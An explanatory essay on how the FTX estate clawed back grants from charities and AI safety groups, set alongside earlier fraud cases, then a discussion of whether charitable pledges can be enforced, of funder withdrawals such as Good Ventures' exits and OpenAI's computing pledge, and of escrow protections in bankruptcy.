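In the summer of 2021, FTX's charity arm sent an unsolicited $200,000 to CarbonPlan, a small nonprofit that studies climate policy. After some agonising, CarbonPlan kept the gift and spent much of it on research into the problems of moving carbon offsets onto blockchains. The FTX estate's lawyers emailed CarbonPlan at the end of December 2023. About six weeks later, CarbonPlan's director announced in *We're returning our unsolicited donation from FTX* (Freeman, 2024) that it would repay the full amount. He wrote that losing $200,000 at the start of a year was painful, but CarbonPlan had enough money that its plans barely changed.

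GiveWell, which recommends global health charities to donors, received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Ventures Fund and directed it to its top charities in May 2022. GiveWell no longer had the money when FTX collapsed. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from unrestricted funds in May 2024, after deducting about $125,000 for costs. In return, the estate agreed not to pursue the health charities.

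Lightcone, then a project of its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), received about $4 million in grants between March and October 2022. By November it had spent nearly all of it, mostly on offices for AI safety researchers and on two online forums. According to Habryka, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had in assets and cash, and the estate refused without a counter-offer. The offer came to 17.5 cents per dollar of grants.

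The estate sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation as defendants. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the complaint alleged that CFAR had ignored the estate's letters for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate asked the court in October to order disclosure.

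The estate wanted about $5 million, including a $1 million deposit that FTX had put into escrow for the purchase of a hotel in Berkeley. Protos reported that the estate described the deposit as an unpaid loan. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. When the escrow company tried to return the deposit, nobody at North Dimension answered. The title company still had the money when the estate sued Lightcone for it.

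Lightcone had settled by the end of 2024. It returned around half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The funding was $4 million, so Lightcone paid about $2 million to the estate and $600,000 to lawyers. The total of about $2.6 million is nearly four times Lightcone's first offer, which the estate had rejected, but well below the $4 million that full repayment would have cost. These figures exclude Habryka's time, and he wrote that the case took most of his energy for a year.

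The estate also investigated the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. In October 2023, the estate asked the court for power to demand documents about $6.5 million that the Center received in 2022. It is unclear how that inquiry ended.

Times in the table run from the bankruptcy filing in November 2022 to the payment, or to the announcement if the payment date is unclear. Dashes mark unknown figures.

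| Grantee | Received | Already spent | Response | Repaid | Legal cost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022, $2.7 million earlier | — | Settled | All of the 2022 money | — | 13 months |
| ARC | $1.25 million | Less than half | Set the money aside at once | All, less expenses | Deducted from repayment | 14 to 25 months |
| GiveWell and New Ventures Fund | $1.5 million | All | Cooperated | Half each, less costs | About $125,000 for GiveWell | 18 months |
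| BERI | — | — | Settled | All | — | — |
| Stanford | $5.5 million (alleged) | — | Negotiated | All (promised) | — | 10 months |
| CarbonPlan | $200,000 | Much of it | Agreed within about six weeks | All | — | 15 months |
| CFAR and Lightcone | About $4 million | Nearly all | Made an offer, then fought a lawsuit | About half | About 15% of the grants | About 2 years |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | — | Under investigation in 2023 | — | — | — |

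### Why the terms differed

Having already spent the money made little difference by itself to whether a grantee repaid it. GiveWell and CarbonPlan had spent theirs and still paid, because they had other money. Lightcone was the only one of these grantees with almost no money left, and the only one that kept a large share of its grant. In a negotiation, a charity's lack of money can help it more than its legal arguments. Running out of money is still a poor strategy, because the charity then can't pay its staff.

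The size of the grant mattered more. The estate's senior lawyers reportedly charged about $2,000 an hour and its junior ones $750 to $1,000. If we guess that a contested lawsuit takes 300 hours, at an average of $1,000 an hour it would cost $300,000, which is more than many Future Fund grantees received. When the estate settled with Effective Ventures, whose American charity had passed some of its FTX money on to others, it told the court that suing many of the smaller recipients would be uneconomical. It added that those recipients might have extra defences, though estates often mention such risks when they want a judge to approve a deal.

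Answering the estate's letters early seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. ARC and GiveWell cooperated, avoided a lawsuit and deducted their costs. Lightcone followed its lawyers' advice not to respond, and the estate sued. But the early responders could also afford to pay, which probably made answering easier. Lightcone might have been sued even if it had replied the same day, because it couldn't have paid what the estate wanted.

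Having another donor who was willing to pay helped grantees most. Effective Ventures had one, and one of Lightcone's funders advanced most of the money for Lightcone's settlement. Grantees can't count on finding such a donor, and Open Philanthropy had already turned Lightcone down.

### The deadline and the cases that remain

On 8 November 2024, just before its deadline for suing, the estate filed 23 lawsuits, according to Fortune (2024). The defendants included the investor Anthony Scaramucci, the exchange Crypto.com and political groups such as FWD.us, which Mark Zuckerberg helped to found. A week earlier, the estate had announced two settlements worth about $21 million in total, one with the bank Evolve and the other with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large charity that manages donors' giving accounts. The Evolve settlement accounted for $12.77 million, according to Bloomberg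 Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024), which leaves about $8 million for the foundation.

Once the deadline had passed, most other American grantees could stop worrying, but some grantees abroad have to wait longer. One recipient in New Zealand, where the period for such claims is six years, doesn't expect to be certain he is safe from a claim until 2028, though he doubts that the estate would hire New Zealand lawyers to recover a small grant.

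One of the late lawsuits was against Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI. It had received $500,000 in March 2022 and another $185,000 on 17 October, less than four weeks before the collapse. The FTX Recovery Trust, which took over the estate's claims after the court confirmed the reorganisation plan, sought to recover the full $685,000. Goodly asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the money had come from FTX's foundation, which wasn't bankrupt.

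On 27 February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let most of the case continue (*Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*). At that stage she had to assume that the trust's allegations were true. The trust alleges that the same insiders ran the companies and the foundation, that the foundation's money came mostly from customers' deposits, and that each payment left an FTX company and reached Goodly on the same day. If the trust can prove this, the court can treat the grants as the companies' own money, and the foundation's separate legal existence won't protect Goodly. Owens also found it easy to see how donations could further a fraud by making Bankman-Fried look good and so encouraging people to invest.

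Given this ruling, anyone who takes money from a company's foundation should find out whether it has its own endowment and managers or forwards the company's cash. Keeping records of who paid also helps. More than three years after the first payment to Goodly, the court still couldn't tell from the complaint whose account the money had come from.

Owens did dismiss the trust's claim for unjust enrichment, an older and more general rule against keeping what one should not have. In Delaware, such a claim usually requires wrongdoing by the recipient, or at least a close connection with the wrongdoer, and the trust had alleged neither. She left the trust free to seek permission to amend the claim. Goodly has had to pay for a defence for well over a year, though no one has accused it of wrongdoing.

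Lawsuits filed at the deadline didn't always recover money. According to Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*, FTX agreed in July 2025 to drop six lawsuits over about $28.75 million in political donations, most of which had gone to Republican-aligned groups. Those donations totaled 42 times what the trust sought from Goodly.

The trust also lost a dispute over money for 1Day Sooner, the pandemic nonprofit that stopped spending its Future Fund grant in 2022. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee who had helped with FTX's charitable giving, had a claim in the bankruptcy for his bonus and wanted $650,000 of it to go to 1Day Sooner. The trust objected, but in January 2026 Owens ruled that it had no credible basis for doing so (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). The judge said the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and the trust faced sanctions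 (Sullivan, *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*, 2026). Two days after the hearing, the trust gave notice of an appeal (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026). The bonus was pay for work, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary grants, but it shows how long a charity can wait for money that an estate disputes.

### Repayments against lost grants

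The known repayments total about $45 million, counting half of $4 million for Lightcone and $8 million for the Silicon Valley foundation. Much of that had nothing to do with AI safety. The Future Fund's unpaid promises came to about twice as much, before counting any grants it would have made later. Losing future money therefore harmed FTX's grantees as a group more than repaying grants did, probably by a wide margin.

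The same was true for Lightcone Infrastructure, even though it had the worst clawback of any AI safety group whose case is public. Its settlement and legal fees were a one-time cost of about $2.6 million, while its annual budget fell by $5 million, from $8 million to $3 million. FTX's collapse caused only part of that fall, because Open Philanthropy also stopped funding Lightcone. When Lightcone appealed for donations in late 2024, it had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month of runway, and expected to spend $3 million over the next twelve months.

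The balance is harder to judge for Effective Ventures, which had to find or give up $26.8 million. FTX had given the American charity nothing in 2020 or 2021 and far more in 2022 than ever before, so it's hard to say how much more FTX would have given if it hadn't collapsed.

### New Era, Madoff and Petters

In some earlier frauds, the charities were investors as well as recipients. The Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, in Pennsylvania, told charities that if they left money with it for about six months, anonymous benefactors would double it. The benefactors did not exist, and the foundation's founder, John Bennett, was paying earlier depositors with later ones' money. The scheme had taken in more than $500 million by the time it collapsed in May 1995, and depositors had lost about $135 million.

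Many of the winners and losers were Christian colleges and ministries that knew one another, and a number of the winners agreed to return their gains so that the losers could recover part of their deposits. A college that had put in $100,000 and taken out $200,000 had a $100,000 gain to give back but could keep its original deposit. Giving up a gain is unpleasant, especially after spending it, but losing a deposit is worse because it was the charity's own money. New Era never had any real benefactors, so no one lost real future grants when it closed.

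Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in December 2008, harmed grantees mainly by ruining their funders. The JEHT Foundation and the Picower Foundation both announced within days that they would close. JEHT, a major supporter of criminal justice reform, depended on a family whose money Madoff managed. Picower, which had reported assets of about $1 billion, supported medical research, including brain research at MIT. The harm to their grantees was almost entirely the loss of future funding.

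Jeffry Picower, the foundation's donor, turned out to have withdrawn far more from Madoff's firm than he had put in. In 2010 his estate agreed to give up $7.2 billion. His widow used some of what remained to start a new foundation, but it opened about three years after the old one closed, longer than most research teams can wait.

Hadassah, an American Jewish women's organisation that supports hospitals in Israel, invested $40 million with Madoff and withdrew more than $130 million over the years. The fraud also created a fictitious balance of $90 million, which Hadassah thought it had lost when the fraud came to light. Hadassah had to pay $45 million under a settlement with Madoff's bankruptcy trustee in December 2010. This repayment was a larger real loss than the missing balance, although Hadassah had been making plans around that money.

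Repayment was also the main worry for charities in the Petters case. Until Minnesota changed its law in 2012, the estate could demand the return of gifts up to six years old, which charities had usually spent long before.

### Whether a grantee owes the money anyway

Some FTX grantees wanted to repay before anyone ordered them to, as ABI noted in early 2023. Others still had money when the deadline passed and had to decide whether to keep it. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, had received two grants totalling $33,000 in summer 2022 and had about a fifth left. The one email she got from the estate looked like a scam, so she ignored it, and nobody followed up. Everyone she knew was keeping their money, but she decided she couldn't justify doing the same.

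Her main argument is about incentives. Taking stolen money away from a thief usually defeats the purpose of the theft, but some of FTX's executives apparently stole partly to fund good causes, so the theft has partly worked if those causes keep the money. She thinks prosperity depends on people being able to trust strangers with their money, and that a general rule allowing theft for good reasons would destroy that trust.

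The argument for repaying is strongest for money the grantee hasn't spent. Returning a researcher's salary wouldn't undo the research, and Elizabeth thinks people should keep what they earned by honest work. She defines spending broadly, including tax due on the grant and, for a friend who had quit a job and changed countries because of FTX money, the cost of moving home. She admits repaying was easy for her, because a freelancer needs savings anyway, and she doesn't think people should ruin their lives to do it.

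One reader of her essay would excuse individuals from repaying more readily than charities. A researcher who spends a year on a project gives up a year's pay elsewhere. If a fraudster gives a cancer charity $500,000 and it spends the money on cancer research, it has given up very little, because it exists to do that work. Repaying would leave it roughly where it would have been without the gift. This seems right for a charity that did more of its usual work, but less fair to one that hired people or turned down other funders because it had the grant. ARC made a similar distinction in 2022, when it called the question more complex for organisations that had already spent the money on projects they wouldn't otherwise have done.

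The best argument against repaying money already spent is that the grantee has to use somebody else's. GiveWell's $625,000 could have paid for its other work, and the donor who helped Lightcone could have supported more research. Neither those donors nor the people their money would have helped stole anything, so somebody innocent bears the loss whether or not the grantee repays. Some of FTX's customers were also much richer than the people a health charity serves. However, the customers never chose to fund any of these projects.

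It can also be hard to tell which of a funder's money was stolen. FTX and Alameda presumably made some honest profits in their early years, and a grant from 2018 may have come from those. Grants from 2022 are a much clearer case, because by then customers had already lost money without knowing it.

The case for returning a grant is weaker if victims are fully repaid some other way, though not equally for every victim. ARC had said that it might reconsider if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full, but it returned the grant anyway. By the time Elizabeth wrote, the estate expected to pay customers about 120% of their claims. She points out that the estate valued those claims at prices on the day of the bankruptcy, and that bitcoin had since risen about sixfold. A customer who had kept one bitcoin on FTX would therefore get back about a fifth of what it was now worth, while a customer who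 had held dollars would get them all back, plus 20% for the wait.

Grantees could find it difficult to return the money at all. For months, Elizabeth wrote to the estate's address for voluntary repayments and got no answer. She planned to give the remaining money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, partly because FTX had never shown much interest in American poverty. Another small grantee's entire grant also went to charity rather than to FTX's customers, split between GiveWell's top charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households.

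## Whether a promised grant can be enforced

Unpaid promises hurt FTX's grantees as a group more than clawback did, so many of them would have gained most from enforcing those promises. That is hard under American law, where a promise to make a gift isn't normally binding because the recipient gives nothing in return. If an uncle promises his niece a car and changes his mind, she usually can't enforce the promise.

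American courts enforce promises to charities much more readily than promises to relatives. Drennan (2015) argues in *Charitable Pledges* that they almost always enforce charitable pledges, citing a count of more than 300 cases since 1817, though he thinks they strain the law to do it. This record may not carry over to research grants, because a funder's lawyers often write in a right to stop paying, which the forms that ordinary donors sign rarely mention.

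### An exchange of promises

A contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return for the other's promise. In June 1921, Mary Yates Johnston pledged $5,000 to Allegheny College, payable thirty days after her death. She wrote on the back of the pledge form that the gift should bear her name and pay for students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 in 1923 and told the college the next year that she was withdrawing the promise. After she died, the college sued her executor for the rest. It lost in two courts before winning in New York's highest court.

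In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1927) found that Johnston's promise was part of an exchange. He reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to attach her name to the scholarship in its circulars and announcements. The college's implied promise was enough to bind her, however little it was worth. Judge Kellogg dissented. Johnston had called the money a gift, and he saw no reason to "strain ourselves to make it, not a gift, but a trade".

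A research grantee usually promises more than a named scholarship, such as a particular project, regular reports and public acknowledgement. If the funder asked for these in return for the money, the grantee has a better case than the college had. But Cardozo noted that giving up other opportunities because of a promised gift may not count as consideration. A researcher might turn down a job because a grant is coming, for example, without the funder having asked for that in return.

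### Reliance by the grantee

If a funder withdraws a promised grant, the researcher may have a claim under promissory estoppel. A court can enforce a promise made without consideration if the funder should have expected the researcher to act on it, the researcher did so, and it would be unjust to let the funder back out.

A Boston-area synagogue tried this argument and lost. During a long illness, a man told his rabbi four or five times, in front of witnesses, that he would give the congregation $25,000. The congregation put the money in its budget and planned to turn a storage room into a library named after him. He died without paying. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (Liacos, 1989), Massachusetts's highest court held that the budget entry merely put the congregation's hopes in writing. The court also found no exchange, since nothing showed that the library plan had led the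 man to make his promise. The congregation's case was weaker still because the promise was oral and the claim was against an estate.

Liacos contrasted the synagogue with a charity that had hired staff and borrowed from banks because it relied on its pledges. For a research group, signing a lease or hiring a postdoc because of a grant would be good evidence of reliance, especially if the group told the funder beforehand. A careful group that waits for the money before hiring anyone therefore has a weaker claim than a reckless one. A court that enforces a promise because of reliance can also limit the award to what justice requires. A group that signed a $120,000 lease because of a $2 million pledge might recover only the cost of the lease.

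### States that require neither

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a simpler rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* that a charitable pledge can bind the donor without proof that the charity relied on it. Few courts have adopted this rule. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found only Iowa and New Jersey courts that had done so without qualification. Courts in Maryland and Massachusetts declined to adopt it.

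The 1974 Iowa case shows how strong the rule can be, because the court enforced a pledge to a new college even though the college had failed. Northwestern Bell, a telephone company, had pledged $15,000 in three yearly instalments, according to Wiki Law School's *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell*. Explaining the reason for such a rule, a New Jersey judge wrote that charities don't actually rely on any particular pledge when they plan, and that courts enforce pledges because they want to encourage giving.

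English courts generally treat a charitable pledge as an unenforceable promise of a gift. In 1934, Canada's Supreme Court called the American cases unsound. A British grantee can avoid the problem by asking the funder to sign the pledge as a deed, a formal document that binds signers even if they get nothing in return.

None of this helps enforce a public promise to give away a fortune. The Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise at least half their wealth to charity, describes itself as "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract" (Park, 2015, *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges*). Even without that disclaimer, such a promise would be hard to enforce because it usually names no grantee who could sue.

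### The clauses that decide it

About 95% of the standard charity pledge forms Drennan examined didn't make clear whether the donor was legally bound. A large research grant normally comes with a longer agreement, and a few of its clauses matter more than the theories above.

A condition makes payment depend on an event. A precise condition, such as hiring four researchers by a certain date, can protect the grantee, because the funder can't easily invent a new objection once the grantee has met it. The funder is almost free to choose whether to pay if the condition is vague, such as progress that satisfies the funder. It is entirely free if its board must approve the grant each year, so a five-year grant on those terms is in effect a one-year grant that may be renewed four times.

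A termination-at-will clause lets the funder stop for any reason, and courts tend to apply such clauses as written. In a dispute over a Massachusetts public contract, Justice Lenk held that ending the contract just to get a better price elsewhere didn't breach the duty of good faith. That was a commercial contract, but a grantee whose funder had found a more promising project could expect a similar ruling. If a funder can stop immediately and owe nothing, a court may decide that the funder never promised anything.

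A notice period requires the funder to keep paying for a fixed time after it decides to stop, and a wind-down clause requires it to cover closing costs such as severance pay and ending a lease. If a grant pays $100,000 a month for three years and the funder stops after twelve months, $2.4 million remains unpaid.

| Terms of the grant | What the funder still owes |
|---|---|
| No right to stop | Up to $2.4 million |
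| Later payments depend on hiring four researchers by month 12 | Up to $2.4 million if the group hired them, otherwise nothing |
| Yearly approval | Nothing |
| Termination at will without notice | Nothing |
| Termination on six months' notice | $600,000 |
| Six months' notice and closing costs up to $300,000 | Up to $900,000 |

The amounts are upper limits partly because a court may deduct what the grantee saves by not doing the work.

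### Pledges in the accounts

A nonprofit's accounts are a poor guide to the value of the pledges it has received. *How New Guidance Affects Accounting for Contributions and Grants*, from ASAE, an association of nonprofit executives, sets out the two-part test in American accounting rules from 2018: a pledge is conditional if the grantee has to overcome a barrier to earn the money and the funder can otherwise take it back or refuse to pay. A measurable performance target is a typical barrier. The grantee can't book a conditional pledge as income until it meets the condition, even if failure is very unlikely. Before 2018, it could ignore a condition it was almost certain to meet, according to Clark Schaefer Hackett's *Improved Guidance for Not-for-Profit Grant and Contribution Accounting*.

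A charity records the full amount of an unconditional pledge at once, including instalments due in later years. Restricting the money to one project doesn't make the pledge conditional. In Drennan's example, a charity receives a pledge of $1 million over five years, records the whole sum in the first year, and then appears to lose money in the other four as it spends the grant.

Suppose a research group has $150,000 in cash, a $2 million pledge on its books and costs of $150,000 a month. The pledge makes the group look rich, but its cash will last only one month. Charities reduce the recorded value of pledges to allow for donors who won't pay. Wesleyan University took off 10%, and United Way's headquarters put the average loss at about 6%. These averages make sense for thousands of small donors, but a group with one large funder will probably collect either nearly everything or very little.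 Before relying on a pledge, its directors should read the termination clause and ask where the funder's money is invested.

### What a pledge is worth in a bankruptcy

If the funder becomes insolvent, a grantee with a binding pledge can file a claim for the unpaid part. State law determines whether the pledge was binding. The Morton Shoe Company pledged $20,000 to a Boston charity before the company went bankrupt, and in 1984 a bankruptcy court allowed the charity's claim. The court found consideration in the charity's agreement to spend the money on its charitable purposes, an agreement almost any grantee could make. Massachusetts's highest court has since said that it isn't bound by that decision.

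If the pledge is enforceable and the funder goes bankrupt, the grantee is an unsecured creditor. Lenders with collateral get its value first, and bankruptcy costs and certain wages and taxes are also paid before the grantee. If unsecured creditors receive 25 cents on the dollar, a $2 million pledge brings in $500,000, perhaps two years later. A termination clause can also reduce the claim itself. If the clause let the funder stop on six months' notice, the estate can argue that it owes only six months' money.

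The estate can also challenge the pledge itself as a fraudulent transfer if the funder made it within the look-back period. Cardozo thought a very small return was enough to make a pledge binding, but a pledge made while the funder was insolvent can withstand that challenge only if the funder received reasonably equivalent value. A pledge that is enforceable while the funder is solvent can therefore still fail if the funder goes bankrupt. The 1998 charitable safe harbour apparently gives pledges no special protection, according to a commentator whom Drennan quotes.

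A Future Fund grantee with a valid claim against one of the bankrupt FTX companies might eventually have recovered the full amount. But the court did not confirm the reorganisation plan until October 2024, twenty months after Kettnaker left Cambridge.

### Why charities rarely sue living donors

A charity's directors may have a legal duty to collect a binding pledge, but they rarely sue a living donor for it. Few religious organisations would consider doing so, according to Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Contributions*. A lawsuit ends the relationship and makes other donors wary of signing pledges.

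Suing is usually a poor financial decision too. As an invented example, suppose a funder owes a research group $500,000, and the group has a 70% chance of winning a lawsuit that would cost $200,000. On average, the group gains $150,000 by suing. But if suing also eliminates a 40% chance of a new $1 million grant, the group loses an average of $400,000 in future funding, which is more than it gains. In AI safety, where a handful of funders supply most of the independent money and talk to one another, that loss could easily be larger.

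Charities risk less by suing an estate than a living donor, because a dead donor won't give again. The executor may even welcome a lawsuit, because the estate's tax deduction can depend on whether the promise was enforceable. Jack Levin promised money to twenty charities at his ninetieth birthday party and died before arranging the gifts. His estate paid the charities $200,000, but the tax court refused a deduction because the promises weren't enforceable in Florida, which cost the family $75,272. Even so, charities can be reluctant to sue estates. Abely recounts that in 2016 Duke University claimed the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge from the estate of Aubrey McClendon, an energy executive, and then withdrew the claim.

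A binding pledge is useful even to a charity that never intends to sue. It can help the charity borrow, and a funder that knows it owes the money is less likely to treat the payment as optional when its plans change.

### Good Ventures

In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, withdrew from several areas of work. It said these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. It apologised to the grantees and told them the decision didn't reflect the value of their work.

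A small share of a large funder's giving can be most of a grantee's income. Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on wild animal welfare, had been getting about half its budget from Open Philanthropy. Its existing grant of $2 million a year ran until June 2026, so it had about two years to adjust. New York University's programme on the same subject received a final $200,000 in July 2024, which Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* (2024) calls an "exit grant".

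Lightcone Infrastructure lost its support in two steps. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone over two years. In 2023, it recommended another $2.96 million, also over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong, Lightcone's online forum, and $370,000 was an exit grant for its other work. Good Ventures then decided not to accept any future recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone attributed this largely to concern about Moskovitz's reputation and said most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding.

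None of these grantees had a promise of renewal, so they had no legal recourse. Even the strictest contract for their existing grants would not have helped unless it committed the funder for longer or required it to give notice before declining to renew.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

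The wording could mean a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power in each of the four years, or that amount spread over all four. It clearly didn't cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

Under either reading, the team seems to have received much less than it expected. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never come close to providing 20%.

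After several US senators asked about the pledge that summer, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. That is a different promise, because "safety efforts" can include routine product testing that OpenAI would have to do anyway. Altman also gave no figures that outsiders could check. OpenAI's later gift to the Alignment Project pays for outside researchers and doesn't replace what the team lost.

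The team had no practical recourse. It was part of OpenAI, so it couldn't sue, and its members had no grant agreement. They could resign and complain in public, and some did. An outside grantee that receives computing power instead of money can protect itself better if its agreement specifies the number of chip-hours due each quarter and what happens if the funder doesn't deliver them.

### The US government's terminated grants

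Early in 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began terminating hundreds of grants, many of them on subjects such as gender identity, diversity and vaccine hesitancy. The awards often covered several years, though NIH approves the money year by year. NIH generally paid for work up to the termination date. Federal rules can also cover costs that a grantee committed to before termination and can't cancel, which works like a limited wind-down clause.

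Researchers, a public health association and sixteen states sued after NIH terminated grants. The government relied on a federal regulation that allows an agency to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The grantees replied that the government couldn't invent new priorities and apply them to old grants without a proper explanation. In June 2025, Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled that the terminations before him were unlawful and ordered NIH to restore the grants.

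In August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend that order, which affected grants worth about $783 million. The majority thought claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. That court can usually award money but can't order an agency to restart a grant, and a laboratory that wins damages three years later may have no staff left. Some grants may not qualify. In 2017 a judge of that court held that an agreement to pay a Louisiana parish for clearing waterways wasn't a contract it could enforce, because the federal government got no direct benefit from the work and so there was no consideration.

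Grantees with a constitutional argument have done better. In September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had cut off about $2.2 billion in research funding to Harvard in retaliation for protected speech. The government appealed. Few other grantees will have evidence as strong or as much money for lawyers.

Future federal grantees will probably have weaker contracts. In August 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise their grant terms so that they could terminate awards for convenience.

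### The funder's case for being free to stop

Funders have good reasons for wanting to be able to withdraw a promised grant. Drennan imagines donors who learn that a charity's executives are living in luxury on its money, or that a school for poor children has moved to a rich suburb. Most American courts would make these donors keep paying. A more ordinary problem in research is that a promising approach may stop working, and the money could then do more good elsewhere.

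Binding pledges can also hurt other grantees. Suppose a funder gives $100 million a year and is legally bound to pay half of it. If its fortune shrinks and it can give only $60 million, the grantees with binding pledges still get their $50 million, while the others drop from $50 million to $10 million. The field still loses $40 million, and the grantees without binding pledges bear all of it.

Still, a funder can drop weak work without having the right to stop funding overnight for any reason. Good Ventures and OpenAI withdrew support because their priorities changed, not because the groups they supported had done anything wrong. Good Ventures said its exit wasn't a judgement on the grantees, and by October 2025 it was again open to funding one of the areas it had declined, research on whether AI systems could matter morally. OpenAI never said that the Superalignment team's work was poor.

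A long notice period looks like the best compromise. Suppose a funder makes a five-year grant of $1 million a year, and there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that the work has turned out badly. If the funder had no right to stop, it would spend about $900,000 on average, or 18% of the grant, on work it no longer wanted. With twelve months' notice, it would spend about $340,000, or 7%. The grantee would always have a year to find other money, and could honestly offer a new researcher at least a year's work.

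## Escrow, trusts and payment in advance

A twelve-month notice clause helps a grantee only if the funder honours it or the grantee is willing to sue. The funder can avoid this problem by giving up the money before the grantee needs it. The simplest way is to pay the whole grant on the first day. A funder that doesn't want to trust a grantee with five years of funding can have a third party hold it instead.

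In either case, the money is protected almost immediately against a funder that changes its mind, but protection against its creditors takes longer because the handover is a payment that a bankruptcy estate can try to recover.

### How an escrow works

In an escrow, a neutral agent, usually a bank or trust company, holds money and releases it when stated conditions are met. Suppose a funder promises a research group $2 million at the start of each of five years. It pays the first $2 million directly and deposits the other $8 million with an agent. The funder, the group and the agent sign the escrow agreement, which specifies when the agent must release each instalment.

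The escrow agent can't judge research, so good conditions are ones it can check from a document, such as audited accounts or a signed statement that the group still employs four researchers on the project. With a vague condition such as "satisfactory progress", the agent would have to ask the funder whether it had been met. A funder that cares about quality can name an independent reviewer whose written verdict binds both sides.

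It also helps the research group if a funder's silence counts as consent to release money from escrow. In *In re Atlantic Gulf Communities Corp.*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware describes a Florida land company that had to put part of its New York customers' payments into escrow until it had built water and sewer lines. Once an engineer certified the work, a state agency had twenty days to respond. If it didn't, the escrow agent could release the money without its consent. A research group could ask for the same rule, so that a funder can't block an instalment by not responding.

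An escrow agent that receives contradictory instructions will usually ask a court to decide between them and seek its legal costs from the parties, as a trust company did in *Dynasty Express Corp. v. Kurtzman*, a dispute over escrowed money from the sale of several car rental companies. The research group may have to wait months for its instalment. An arbitration clause with a short deadline reduces the delay.

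Finally, the agreement has to specify who gets the money if the group closes or misses its conditions. Naming another research charity is safer than returning the money to the funder, which would give the funder's estate something to claim. The Florida company's escrow still held about $8.5 million when the company went bankrupt for the second time. The trustee wrote to about 9,000 customers, and 346 of them established a right to a total of $292,140. Many others had sold their lots and no longer had any interest in the sewers, so the court gave their $3.5 million to the estate.

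### Escrow in the funder's bankruptcy

Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate takes all the bankrupt's "legal or equitable interests" in property, meaning formal ownership (legal title) and rights to benefit from the property. In many states, someone who puts money into escrow keeps legal title until the agent releases it. The land company's trustee argued that the escrow therefore belonged to the estate, but the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware disagreed. The estate gets only what the company had, which was a right to the money if it built the sewers. Donovan describes *In re Expert South Tulsa*, in which the Tenth Circuit reached the same result under Oklahoma law. If the funder in the example fails in year three, its estate gets the funder's right to any leftover money, and the agent should keep paying the group.

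According to Blank Rome's *Escrow Agreements* (2020), courts deciding whether an account is an escrow look beyond its name to who set it up, who controls it, where the money came from, whom it benefits and what it is for. In a 1995 Fifth Circuit case, a company was holding $50,000 when a former employee went bankrupt. The court concluded that the money wasn't in escrow and that the employee had an ownership interest in it, so the bankruptcy trustee could claim it. A funder that keeps grant money in its own account under the label "AI safety grants" gives the grantee even less protection.

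A contract might say that unused money returns to the funder unless the funder becomes insolvent, in which case the group keeps it. That probably won't work, because under the U.S. Code a bankrupt funder's interest in the money passes to the estate despite any clause that would end it because of insolvency. To avoid this, the funder has to give up its right to a refund at the start.

Even if an escrow is well drafted, the estate can still attack the deposit as a fraudulent transfer if the funder made it within the look-back period (two years under federal law and often four under state law). Several million unspent dollars in a bank account are an obvious target. Arrowsmith and Falabella point out in *A Trustee's Dilemma* that trustees owe creditors a duty to make reasonable efforts to recover such money, even from innocent charities.

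If the funder was dishonest or insolvent when it made the deposit, the group mostly has to wait for the look-back period to pass. That period should run from the deposit, but if the funder kept the power to cancel, the estate can argue that each release was the real transfer and restarted the period.

Escrow would therefore have done little for the FTX Future Fund's grantees, because every deposit would have been recent.

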